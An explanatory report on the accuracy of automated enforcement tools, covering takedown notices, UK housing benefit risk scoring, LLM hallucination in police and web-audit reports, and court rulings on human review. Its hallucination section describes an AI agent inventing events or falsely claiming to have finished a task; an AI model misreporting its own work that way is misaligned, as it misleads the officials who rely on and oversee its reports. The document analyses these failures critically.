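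No court ruled on these requests, so "questionable" does not mean wrong. The critical article *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection From Small Copyright Owners!* points out that the sample is also limited, because it came from Lumen, an archive in which most of the notices are addressed to Google. Google helped to pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues state that it had no part in the methods and did not see the results before publication. The objection to the funding seems weaker than the one about coverage. Because of the limited coverage, the 30% figure can't represent takedown requests in general.

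In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, most of which did not come from automated systems, 70% raised serious questions. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that human senders are "even worse on average" and that the trouble with automation is its volume, which makes human review difficult or impossible. But one person sent 53% of the image-search requests, and all of that person's were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the questionable share would be about 36%, not far from the automated figure.

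According to Copyright Evidence's summary of the research, *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*, automated requests mostly had problems identifying the work, while requests from small copyright holders more often had a problem with the underlying claim. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer of automated flags to check first that the thing described is there.

Volumes have grown greatly since then. Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, many of them for addresses that Google had never indexed, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. On YouTube, copyright holders made 2.2 billion claims in 2024 through Content ID, the system that matches uploaded videos against their works. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of the automated claims and 1.13% of the manual ones.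 More than 65% of disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

Uploaders defeated about one automated claim in 300 (65% of the 0.54% that they disputed), but the share of claims that were wrong could be higher or lower. An uploader may accept a wrong claim because disputing it is not worth the trouble. Some of the claims that uploaders defeated may also have been valid, because disputes are not judged independently. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant decides whether to uphold the claim, which expires if the claimant does not respond within 30 days.

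A consumer authority that judged its software by the number of appeals would have the same problem, especially if businesses give up the right to appeal when they settle, as the AA did. To measure precision, it has to have people check every flag in a random sample, including those that nobody contested.

### Housing benefit reviews in the UK

Local councils in Britain pay housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores each claim by how likely the payment is to need changing. DWP's circular to councils, *A9/2020* (2020), reports that in a 2019 pilot with 16 councils, 64% of staff reviews of high-risk claims led to a change, compared with 22% for medium-risk claims. Because of these results, the department began marking the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country and paying councils to review up to half of them in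 the first six months.

The results in normal use were much worse. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* reports that only 34% of reviews changed a payment, and that over three years the system flagged almost 380,000 people who were getting the right amount. The group campaigns against this kind of profiling, but it obtained the data from DWP.

Big Brother Watch also gives a figure of 200,000, which is the number of unnecessary reviews beyond what the pilot had led people to expect, not the total. If the 380,000 unnecessary reviews were 66% of all reviews, there were about 576,000 reviews. At the pilot's rate, 64% of these would have been necessary and around 207,000 unnecessary, so the excess is roughly 170,000. Big Brother Watch gets a higher number because it puts the pilot's rate at 68%. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024)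 gives an estimate of £4.4 million for "pointless checks", which also seems to cover only the excess. At the £21.43 per review allowed in DWP's circular, 380,000 reviews would cost about £8.1 million.

Even the 34% may overstate the system's accuracy. If a claimant loses the benefit because they did not answer the council's letters, the council can count this as a successful review, according to DWP's *Appendix A*, a list of answers to councils' questions. Some of those claimants may have been entitled to the full amount. A change in benefit is also not evidence of fraud, since the outcomes include increases.

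Rossi and Parkin's interviewees thought of a wrong flag at the screening stage as a waste of an official's time. In housing benefit reviews, a wrong flag also burdens the claimant. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* tells residents that being selected for a review does not mean the council suspects them of anything, but the council suspends the claim of anyone who doesn't complete the review within a month. The scheme is still running, and in 2026/27 Test Valley is reviewing only pension-age claims.

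Several things could explain the drop from 64% to 34%. The sixteen councils may not have been typical of the country. The model also doesn't account for recent reviews, so a claim that a council has just checked can stay near the top of the list. It gives high scores to people in supported accommodation, partly because their claims end two to three times as often as other claims. If many of these people move out and tell the council themselves, the model is predicting changes that the council would learn about without a review.

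A much simpler method had done better. In 2019 councils reviewed 72,000 claims from self-employed people whose declared earnings had not changed for over a year, and 75% of the reviews led to a change. Few self-employed people earn exactly the same amount two years in a row, so the base rate of claims needing a change was probably high in this group.

### Setting the threshold

Most detection software scores each case, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more breaches but also produces more wrong flags. In DWP's pilot, 100 reviews of high-risk claims found 64 that needed changing. Extending the reviews to medium-risk claims would have found only 22 more for each additional 100. The average precision of a list is therefore a poor guide to the cases just above the threshold, which are usually the weakest.

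DWP's system flags a fixed 400,000 claims, however accurate the payments are, rather than all claims above a set level of risk. The caseload has been shrinking as people move to Universal Credit, a newer benefit. Unless the department lowers the number, the system will flag a growing share of claimants and include claims further down the risk ranking. A consumer authority whose software listed the "worst" 500 shops every year would have the same problem if most shops improved.

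The alternative is to decide how bad each type of mistake is. If the scores are reliable probabilities, an authority that wants to minimise the total cost of its mistakes should act when:

probability of a breach > cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed breach)

If missing a breach is four times as bad as making an unnecessary check, the authority should check every case where the probability of a breach is above 20%. If fining an innocent business is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the authority should not fine any business whose probability of guilt is below 90%. How bad one error is relative to the other is a value judgement that the software cannot make.

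A prompt's wording can move the threshold unintentionally. The auditor role in Sun and colleagues' prompt did this, and their figures imply that it raised the false-positive rate from about 23% to 42%. The example scenarios did more than move the threshold back, because that alone would have lowered recall, and recall did not fall.

### What a confidence score means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so about 80% of the flags with a score of 80% should be correct. Software can rank cases well without being calibrated, because halving every score would leave the order unchanged. DWP's circular calls its model "a good predictor" because high-risk claims changed more often than medium-risk ones. That shows the ranking worked in the pilot, but not that the predicted probabilities were right.

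Sun and colleagues' agent attached a confidence score to each pattern it reported. The study measures accuracy by prompt and by pattern but does not compare it with these scores, so flags scored at 90% might be correct nine times in ten or only six. To find out, an authority would have to group the flags by score, have people check a random sample from each group, and compare the share of correct flags with the scores.

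The sample has to come from the market where the authority will use the tool, because calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated on the data brokers' sites, where 37% of the checks found a real pattern. Before the software analyzes a case, the odds of a pattern are about 0.6 to 1. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence on the page has multiplied the odds by about 15. In a market with a base rate of 5%, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same evidence raises them to about 15 to 19, a probability of about 44%.

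That figure is only the probability that the design is on the page. If half of such designs are lawful, the probability of a breach is 22%, but the automated report would still show 90%.

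## Hallucination in enforcement reports

Software that checks websites hallucinates when it reports something that is not in the evidence record it draws on. For example, an automated report contains a hallucination if it lists a pre-ticked insurance box that does not appear in the screenshots or page code.

Three other errors can look like hallucination to someone who reads only the report. Suppose the software checks a gym's sign-up page. The page offers personal training with the price beside it, mentions a £20 joining fee in small print and has a countdown timer, which the gym removes a week later.

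| Error | In the automated report | In the evidence record | On the live page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A pre-ticked insurance box | No such box | No such box |
| Misclassification | Personal training, labelled a hidden cost | The offer, with its price | The offer, with its price |
| Omission | Nothing about the joining fee | The fee, in small print | The fee, in small print |
| Outdated information | A countdown timer | The timer | No timer |

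A box the AI invented and a timer the gym has since removed will both be missing from the gym's live page, so a reviewer who checks only that page could dismiss a real breach. Outdated information can also come from the model itself. A chatbot that answers a question about a company's cancellation policy without opening the page may describe the policy as it was when the model was trained.

### How a language model fills a gap

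An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the prompt, any page or screenshot it has received and the text it has written so far. The software then picks one of the likely tokens and repeats the process. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, explains in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that the model does not establish whether a statement is true before producing it.

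A language model usually describes a source accurately when the source contains the answer, because the source makes the right words likely. When the answer is missing, the model may fill the gap with a plausible guess. Suppose a tool has to describe how customers cancel a subscription, but the screenshot ends just below the heading "How to cancel". The tool might write "customers must call during office hours" because many companies require a phone call. The real page may have an online cancellation button further down. A prompt that requires an answer in every field makes such a guess more likely than one that allows "not captured".

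A later step can then repeat the guess as fact. Many tools have one model take notes on each page and another turn the notes into a report. If the notes contain the invented phone requirement, the second model can summarise them perfectly and still produce a false report. Checking the report against the notes would not reveal the error, because both contain it. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help either, because, as Thorne points out, the explanation may be newly generated text and not a record of how the model reached the answer.

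### What hallucinations look like in a report

An invented page element, such as the insurance box, is usually the easiest kind of hallucination to check because a reviewer can look for it in the screenshot. A false quotation can be more subtle. If the software changes "Offer ends soon" to "Offer ends at midnight", it makes the shop look worse by replacing a vague claim with one that an investigator could prove false.

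Software can also wrongly report that a feature is missing, as Rossi and Parkin's interviewees found. This differs from an omission, in which the report leaves out something on the page. A false claim that something is missing is hard to check. A screenshot without a "reject" button does not prove that the site has none, so the reviewer may have to search several pages. These errors matter a lot in enforcement because the absence of a button or a price is often the suspected breach.

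An agent invents an event when it reports something that never happened, such as clicking "cancel" and getting an error message. A related error is falsely claiming to have finished a task. A recording of the visit can expose both.

To check a legal citation, the reviewer needs the text of the law as well as the evidence record. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate users, but it doesn't mention countdown timers. If a report quotes the article as banning "fake countdown timers", the quotation is a hallucination. Applying the article to a small shop selling only its own goods is an ordinary legal mistake, because such a shop is not an online platform.

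All of these errors are harder to notice in fluent prose than in a list of scores. A reader who sees a score of 52% knows to be careful, but an LLM can describe a real box and an invented one with equal confidence, and precise details such as a date or a price make it seem that somebody checked.

### The football match that never happened

In November 2025 Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police wanted to keep the Israeli club's fans away. On 16 October the safety advisory group, which advises the city council on public events, agreed. The decision drew heavy criticism, and the group asked the police to put their evidence in writing for a new discussion on 24 October.

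The police report for that meeting listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. That match never took place, but the error was plausible because West Ham played a different club that day. Cooke's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), a letter from the chief inspector to the home secretary, reports that an interviewee from the force told the police inspectorate the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

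Several people could have caught the error. Some of the material in the report never went through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the document. The officer who wrote it apparently had approval from the most senior level of the force. The advisory group did not catch the error either. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the police had failed to do "even basic due diligence" and that the group had not challenged them enough.

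According to The Jewish Chronicle, the error became public on 1 December, when Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the MPs that West Ham had never played Maccabi. This was 38 days after the advisory group received the report and almost four weeks after Aston Villa played Maccabi without the visiting fans.

It took another six weeks to establish where the match had come from. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told the MPs that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search and said that the force did not use AI. On 12 January he wrote to say that it had come from Copilot. The committee accepted that he had not known. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that the staff involved did not initially tell their chiefs about it.

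The invented match cannot have caused the original ban on 16 October, because it first appeared in the report for 24 October. Other AI output may have contributed. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October included material from an AI search about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Cooke notes that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

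People made some of the errors without using AI. The report put the number of police deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. An invented match would have been easier to accept in a document that already exaggerated the danger from Maccabi's fans.

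On 14 January 2026 the home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). He stepped down the same month (Coventry Observer, *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*). In August the IOPC, the watchdog for police conduct in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

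### The officer who became a frog

A much more obvious error occurred in Heber City, Utah, where police were testing software that turns body-camera footage into written reports. According to FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, the software picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background, and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) dates this to December 2025. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," Sergeant Rick Keel told FOX 13.

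The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) gives another version of the story. Heber City's police chief, Parker Sever, told the city council about the frog in late October, before the city's own test had begun. He had heard about it from a son-in-law who worked for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city. In this version, the film was *Harry Potter*, and the police report also included a magic book that granted wishes. Either two departments had almost the same accident, or a single story spread from one to the other.

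It is also unclear who first noticed the sentence about the frog and whether it got beyond a draft, but there is no sign that it affected a case. Sever said that in Heber City an officer signs off each report, a supervisor checks it for completeness and accuracy, and the records department often sends reports back.

Sever recalled thinking when reading the report, "Man, this really looks like an officer wrote it." The frog was the only sign that something was wrong. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have added a threat or a second suspect, which would have looked normal in a police report.

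The frog was only partly invented, because the film's dialogue was in the recording. The software treated the dialogue as something happening at the scene, which resembles misclassification, and then described a transformation that the officer never went through. Web pages create similar risks. A tool could process a shop's blog post about other companies' fake timers and report that the shop uses one, or present a customer's complaint about being charged twice as something the software detected.

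The error did not deter Heber City police from using AI. When FOX 13 watched a staged traffic stop, the software's report was fairly normal but still needed corrections. By May 2026 the department was using AI to draft reports. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever said a report that once took an hour now took about ten minutes. Sever also thought the AI's reports were better than those officers had written before.

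### Disclosure and sign-off rules

In June 2026, police forces in England and Wales were under orders to stop using AI for court statements and some other criminal justice work. Several had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026). Utah and California allow AI-written police reports but require disclosure and an officer's sign-off. Utah's rules, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect in May 2025, so they already applied when the frog error occurred. California's are in section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

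| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | A prominent statement that AI wrote all or part of the report, with the name of each program |
| Sign-off | The author has read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer has reviewed the report and its facts are true and correct |
| AI's first draft | No requirement to keep it | The agency keeps it as long as the final report |
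| Audit trail | None required | Who used the AI, and which footage it used |
| Scope | Police reports and other law enforcement records | Reports that AI drafts from camera footage or an officer's dictation |

California's requirement to keep the first draft addresses the difficulty of telling the AI's writing from the officer's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined Draft One, a report-writing product from the police supplier Axon, and found that it is "often impossible to tell" which parts each wrote, according to HR Grapevine (2026). Draft One did not keep its original draft when Heber City tested it, though it logged who used the tool and with what evidence.

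But comparing the draft with the final report shows only what the officer changed. An invented detail the officer overlooked appears in both. Someone has to compare the report with the footage to find it, and neither state requires this. California's audit trail at least identifies the right footage for a defence lawyer who wants to check.

Both states rely heavily on the officer's memory, which the draft may alter. David Ferguson of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told The Park Record that people who compare notes tend to absorb each other's observations, and that an officer who reads an AI draft could testify to what the software observed. Ferguson also expects some officers to cut a ten-minute review to 30 seconds. Sever answered that supervisors and records staff would catch faulty reports. They would probably catch an absurd error such as a frog, but they may not notice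 that a suspect's jacket is the wrong colour, because they weren't at the scene.

The rules also depend on people admitting that they used AI. In West Midlands, the chief constable denied for weeks that the force had used it, apparently in good faith. California's definition covers only software that drafts reports from footage or dictation, so it would not cover a Copilot search copied into a briefing, though Utah's broader wording probably would.

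Utah's law also leaves the choice of software safeguards to each department. Draft One has a setting that inserts obvious errors into every draft, which the officer must correct before continuing. The Summit County sheriff's office considered this setting essential, but found the time savings unimpressive with it on and decided not to keep the product. Heber City had the setting turned off, and Sever had not known it existed.

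The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which safeguards their software offers and whether officers must use them. It would not have required agencies to turn any of the safeguards on. The Senate passed the bill with no votes against, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

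### How common hallucinations are in web audits

Neither Sun and colleagues' audit of data brokers nor Kocyigit and colleagues' test of single screenshots counts hallucinations separately. The audit's figures imply that at most 1.5% of the GPT-5 agent's explanations for correct flags lacked supporting evidence. The rate is probably higher among false positives, since inventing a page element can cause one. The screenshot test, which used GPT-4o, gives no rate because its experts rated explanations rather than counting inventions. Newer models may do better than GPT-5 or GPT-4o.

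A low error rate can still affect many reports, because each report contains many statements. If every statement has the same independent chance *h* of being invented, the chance that a report with *n* statements contains at least one invention is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

With *h* at 1.5% and 20 statements, this is 26%. The 1.5% is only an illustration, because it comes from explanations of correct flags, not from individual statements.

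### What retrieval, matching and a second model can catch

Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers, helps when those documents contain the missing fact. The GPT-4o tool retrieved definitions of dark patterns from research papers, but these did not show whether a particular box was ticked. Copilot, which the West Midlands staff used as a search tool, still produced the fictitious West Ham match. A search for a match that never took place can only return pages about something else, and the model then has to detect that they don't answer the question.

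Quotation matching is a simpler check. A program searches the saved page for each quoted phrase in the report and rejects any that it can't find. This catches invented wording very reliably if the saved text is complete, though it can wrongly reject a real quotation that appears only inside an image. The same method works for quotations from laws. It doesn't catch a false paraphrase, a feature wrongly reported as missing or a genuine quotation that is misinterpreted. The frog error might have passed this check, because the audio could well have included a line about becoming a frog.

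A second model can check paraphrases too, if it receives the evidence along with the report. If it catches 80% of inventions, *h* in the example above falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, and the chance of at least one invention in a report of 20 statements falls from 26% to about 6%. This assumes that the second model is equally likely to catch any invention. But if both models receive the same cropped screenshot, both may wrongly infer that customers have to phone to cancel. A second model that receives only the report might flag an officer who turns into a frog, but it would be unlikely to flag an invented football match with a plausible date. It may also reject true statements, causing the authority to miss some real breaches.

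Software can also mark missing information instead of filling it in. Draft One's drafts contain prompts for details such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer has to edit or delete each prompt before continuing. A web-auditing tool could do the same by writing "final price not captured" when its visit ended before the payment page.

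## Why courts and regulators require a human check

Courts and lawmakers want an official to check an automated report before an authority acts on it, for four main reasons. Automated results contain errors. A penalty needs evidence about the particular person or business. The accused must be able to understand the case and answer it, and an identifiable official must be responsible for the decision. The leading judgments concern air passengers, phone records and welfare payments, so a consumer authority that scans websites has to apply them by analogy.

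### Errors in passenger screening

Under a draft agreement, the EU planned to send Canada airline booking records, which include passengers' names, itineraries, payment details and baggage. Software in Canada would compare these records with databases and pre-set models of suspicious travel. The EU's Court of Justice reviewed the agreement in *Opinion 1/15* and reasoned that the software's results would "necessarily present some margin of error" because it worked from unverified data and general models (CJEU, 2017). The French government and the European Commission conceded this at the hearing.

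The draft already barred Canada from relying solely on automated means for any decision that would significantly harm a passenger. The Court interpreted this ban as requiring a person to re-examine every positive result individually before Canada acted against the passenger. Canada could not base that action "solely and decisively" on the automated result.

Another figure in the opinion shows how easily errors could outnumber correct results. About 28 million people flew between the EU and Canada from April 2014 to March 2015, and the Commission credited passenger data with 178 arrests. If the software had caught all 178 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else, it would have produced about 28,000 false positives, or about 157 for every correct flag.

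In October 2020 the CJEU extended the rule to phone and internet records in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about software that searches everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. Under paragraph 182, a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure that adversely affects the individual concerned. One of the Court's examples is collecting the individual's data in real time, so the check has to come before closer surveillance, long before any penalty. A consumer authority could follow the same principle by checking a flag before it demands a shop's stock records, because complying takes the shop time even if it is innocent.

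By 2022 the Court had error figures for passenger-screening software. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian human rights group challenged the EU's own passenger-data directive, under which each country has a unit that screens travellers. The software produces a "hit", an official reviews it, and only a confirmed "match" goes to the police or another authority. The CJEU (2022) cited Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human review showed that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six of the people it identified. Its precision was therefore at most 17%. This figure assumes the reviewers were right, and it does not measure how many real suspects they let go.

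The Court let the directive stand. It accepted in paragraph 123 that the false positives made the system less suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but the system had still identified some dangerous passengers. According to paragraph 124, the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people. If the reviewers approved every hit, at least five in six of the people reported to the police would be reported by mistake, and the Court's main reason for tolerating the errors would no longer hold.

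Paragraphs 202 to 213 explain what the verification involves. Each country must make sure that its reviewers have "objective review criteria" for deciding whether a hit concerns a possible terrorist or serious criminal, and whether the software has discriminated. The unit must document both the human review and the automated processing. Reviewers must not pass a result on if they find no reasonable suspicion. If the reviewers disagree with the software, the police must give preference to the reviewers' conclusion.

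An objective criterion for a countdown timer might be that a recording shows the clock restarting with the same offer. A criterion such as "the timer seems misleading" would leave each reviewer to apply a personal standard. The Court gave no detailed test of its own for telling meaningful from nominal review.

A later case, closer to web enforcement, concerned a French agency that warns internet users who share copyrighted works and can refer repeat offenders for prosecution. Copyright holders' representatives collect the internet addresses, and the agency identifies the users. The CJEU (2024) held that in some situations a court or an independent body must first approve the agency's use of a person's identity, and that this review cannot be entirely automated. Someone has to weigh the investigation against the person's privacy, even if the software never makes a mistake.

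### A debt without evidence

An error rate describes a group of cases, but a penalty falls on one person or business. If a tool is right about 95 shops in every 100, that is a good reason to investigate the next shop it flags, but it does not show that this shop's timer restarted.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the risk of making decisions without evidence about the individual. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only an annual total. If a recipient did not supply payslips or other details, the software could divide that total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

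Suppose a student earns A$20,800 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the earnings over the whole year, as if the student had earned A$800 every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$350 a fortnight and a total debt of A$4,550, when the student owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't.

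Deanna Amato, a local government worker from Melbourne, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded, and in November 2019 the court declared that the decision-maker had no material capable of showing that she owed the money or the 10% penalty added to it. Because the parties agreed on the orders, the court did not have to decide a contested argument about averaging. The government had already stopped relying on averaging alone to raise new debts.

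A class action followed, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021. He said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund or cancel the debts and to pay a further A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a second claim.

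A person who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved the student's debt under Robodebt, which is often described as a failure to keep people involved, because the division by 26 was correct. Only someone who looked for payslips, as staff had commonly done before the scheme, could have found the mistake. A consumer official could likewise miss a mistake by confirming that a timer appears in the screenshot without checking what happened when it reached zero.

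### Understanding the case and answering it

An accused business may have information that the software and the official lack. It can produce its stock records, or explain that a timer restarted because of an hour-long fault. To do this, it needs to know which page the authority objects to, when the software saved that page and which rule the page supposedly breaks. If the authority says only that the page scored 90% for "false urgency", the business has nothing specific to answer.

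In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU held that passengers must be "able to understand how those criteria and those programs work" so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. But if the passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operated. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security. The Court also required an understandable explanation of the human reviewers' criteria.

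It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because it might be impossible to find out why such a system had identified someone. An LLM that stays the same between checks might not be banned, but it is no easier to understand, and its explanations of itself are unreliable. The official therefore has to give reasons that the business can test against the evidence record, and these reasons should still make sense without any mention of the software.

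### An official who answers for the decision

Under the passenger-data ruling, the police or other authority that acts on a match must make sure both the automated processing and the human review were lawful. It can't blame the software or the screening unit. The CJEU also held that those who carry out and supervise the checks need enough staff and equipment. It did not explicitly require the reviewer to be named, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a review if the records don't show who did it.

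In the Australian tax case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, but the tax office later demanded the interest. An official had entered some details into a template, but nobody had decided to cancel the interest. Two of the three appeal judges held that there had been no decision, so the letter did not bind the tax office.

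This reasoning could help or hurt a business. If nobody at an authority has considered a fine, the business can argue that no valid decision exists. But a shop might also be unable to rely on an automated message saying that its website complies with the law. When an official has made the decision and recorded the reasons, both sides know their legal position.

The official may also have to answer questions in court. In the West Midlands case, the chief constable did not know where the invented football match had come from. If a judge asks how an authority knows that a timer was fake, someone who has seen the recording needs to answer.

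### US police and files that nobody has opened

American courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it but no person has viewed it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before a search. It does not restrict private companies, so once a company has searched something, the police may repeat the search without a warrant if they go no further. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this rule to allow drug agents to look inside a parcel that FedEx staff had already opened. In 1980 it had ruled against FBI agents who watched a film after a private party had only read the labels on the boxes and held the film up to the light.

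Google searches its users' files for child sexual abuse material. After a trained employee has classified an image, software calculates its hash, a string of characters that identifies the file. If the same hash turns up in another account, Google can report that file without anyone opening it.

In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments in this way, with only a general category for each, and an agent opened them without a warrant. The court held that the agent had gone further than Google, because he learned exactly what the images showed and confirmed that they were illegal. It compared Google's categories to the labels on the film boxes. The Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit in March 2026 also required a warrant.

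The Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in *Miller* (2020) had reached the opposite conclusion. They considered hash matching so reliable that the police learned nothing new by opening the file. The Eleventh Circuit sided with them in *United States v. Brillhart* in July 2026, which made the split three to three. It reasoned that software calculates a hash from the same data that produces the picture, so the hash is not a label. When a file's hash matches that of an image a person has already classified, in the court's view, there is a "virtual certainty" that the police will find nothing else of significance.

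Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit left the question open in *United States v. Johnson* (2026). Google's video-matching tool also detects altered copies, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. They still upheld the conviction because the police had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's statement that they didn't need a warrant.

These cases are about searches, not about whether the software is accurate enough to justify a penalty. The Ninth Circuit would have required a warrant even for an exact duplicate, because the suspect had a privacy interest in his own copy. The Second Circuit thought the match might well be good enough to get a warrant. Accuracy matters more to the Eleventh Circuit, but only because it determines whether the police learn anything new by opening the file.

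The officer did the human check by opening the file, and the dispute was over whether that required a warrant. *Wilson* therefore does not establish that a person must verify a flag before a penalty, nor does *Brillhart* establish that an authority can skip verification. Neither case affects an official who looks at a shop's public website, which anyone may open.

The argument in *Brillhart* would also fit dark patterns poorly. Hash matching looks for copies of material that a person has already judged, although it repeats any mistake that person made. A dark-pattern detector has to classify each page anew. Even with the best prompt in Sun and colleagues' test, about one flag in eight was wrong, which is far from virtual certainty.

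### What protects a company

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example, when national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The right belongs to natural persons, meaning human beings, so a limited company cannot use it, though a sole trader given the same automated fine probably can.

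The CJEU's rulings on passenger data and phone records are also of limited use to companies, because they rest mainly on the rights to privacy and data protection. A company facing a fine relies instead on its rights of defence, which let it see the evidence, respond before the authority decides, receive reasons and challenge the decision in court. The authority also has to prove the breach.

The CJEU applied that rule to a computer system's records in *Eturas* (2016). Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies in Lithuania. It sent them a message through the system about a cap on discounts, and the software then applied the cap. Lithuania's competition authority fined 30 agencies for price-fixing. The Court held that proof of sending the message was not enough to establish that an agency knew about it. The authority could infer knowledge from the message together with other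 evidence, but the agencies had to have a chance to rebut that inference.

Consumer law can shift part of the burden of proof to the business. Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member countries to let their courts or authorities ask traders for evidence that their factual claims are accurate. If the evidence is missing or insufficient, they may treat the claim as false. This helps with messages such as "only two left", which an authority can't verify from the page. But it also makes AI hallucinations more dangerous, because a shop might have to prove a claim it never made. An official should find the message in the evidence record before asking the shop to justify it.

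Some national laws restrict automated decisions regardless of whom they affect. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgement. An order to remove a misleading design would rarely meet these conditions, because someone has to judge whether the design misleads people.

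The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but tools that search websites for breaches of consumer law do not generally count as high-risk. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, and consumer protection is not among them. Its law enforcement entries apply to authorities that deal with criminal offences, and most concern tools that assess individuals, such as software that predicts reoffending. Another entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research facts and apply the law, but a consumer regulator is usually an administrative body.

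The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, so a detector might qualify if a country prosecuted misleading sales practices as crimes and used the detector for that purpose. For most consumer authorities, however, the duty to check a flag has to come from general administrative law. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions does not supply that duty either, because it is also limited to systems on the list.

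### Is a right of appeal enough?

An authority might argue that it can skip the check if businesses can appeal, because most flags may be correct and businesses have the best reason to find the mistakes. Relying on appeals has some legal support. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority, which had both investigated the company and decided the case, because the Italian courts could review the decision fully. For a warning letter with no further consequences, checking every flag in advance may not be worth the effort.

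But officials had investigated Menarini before they fined it, so the judgment gives little support to fines that nobody has checked. Some of the harm also happens before an appeal. Amato found out about her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund to pay it. Some legal systems suspend a fine until the appeal is over, but that doesn't protect the company's reputation or spare it legal fees.

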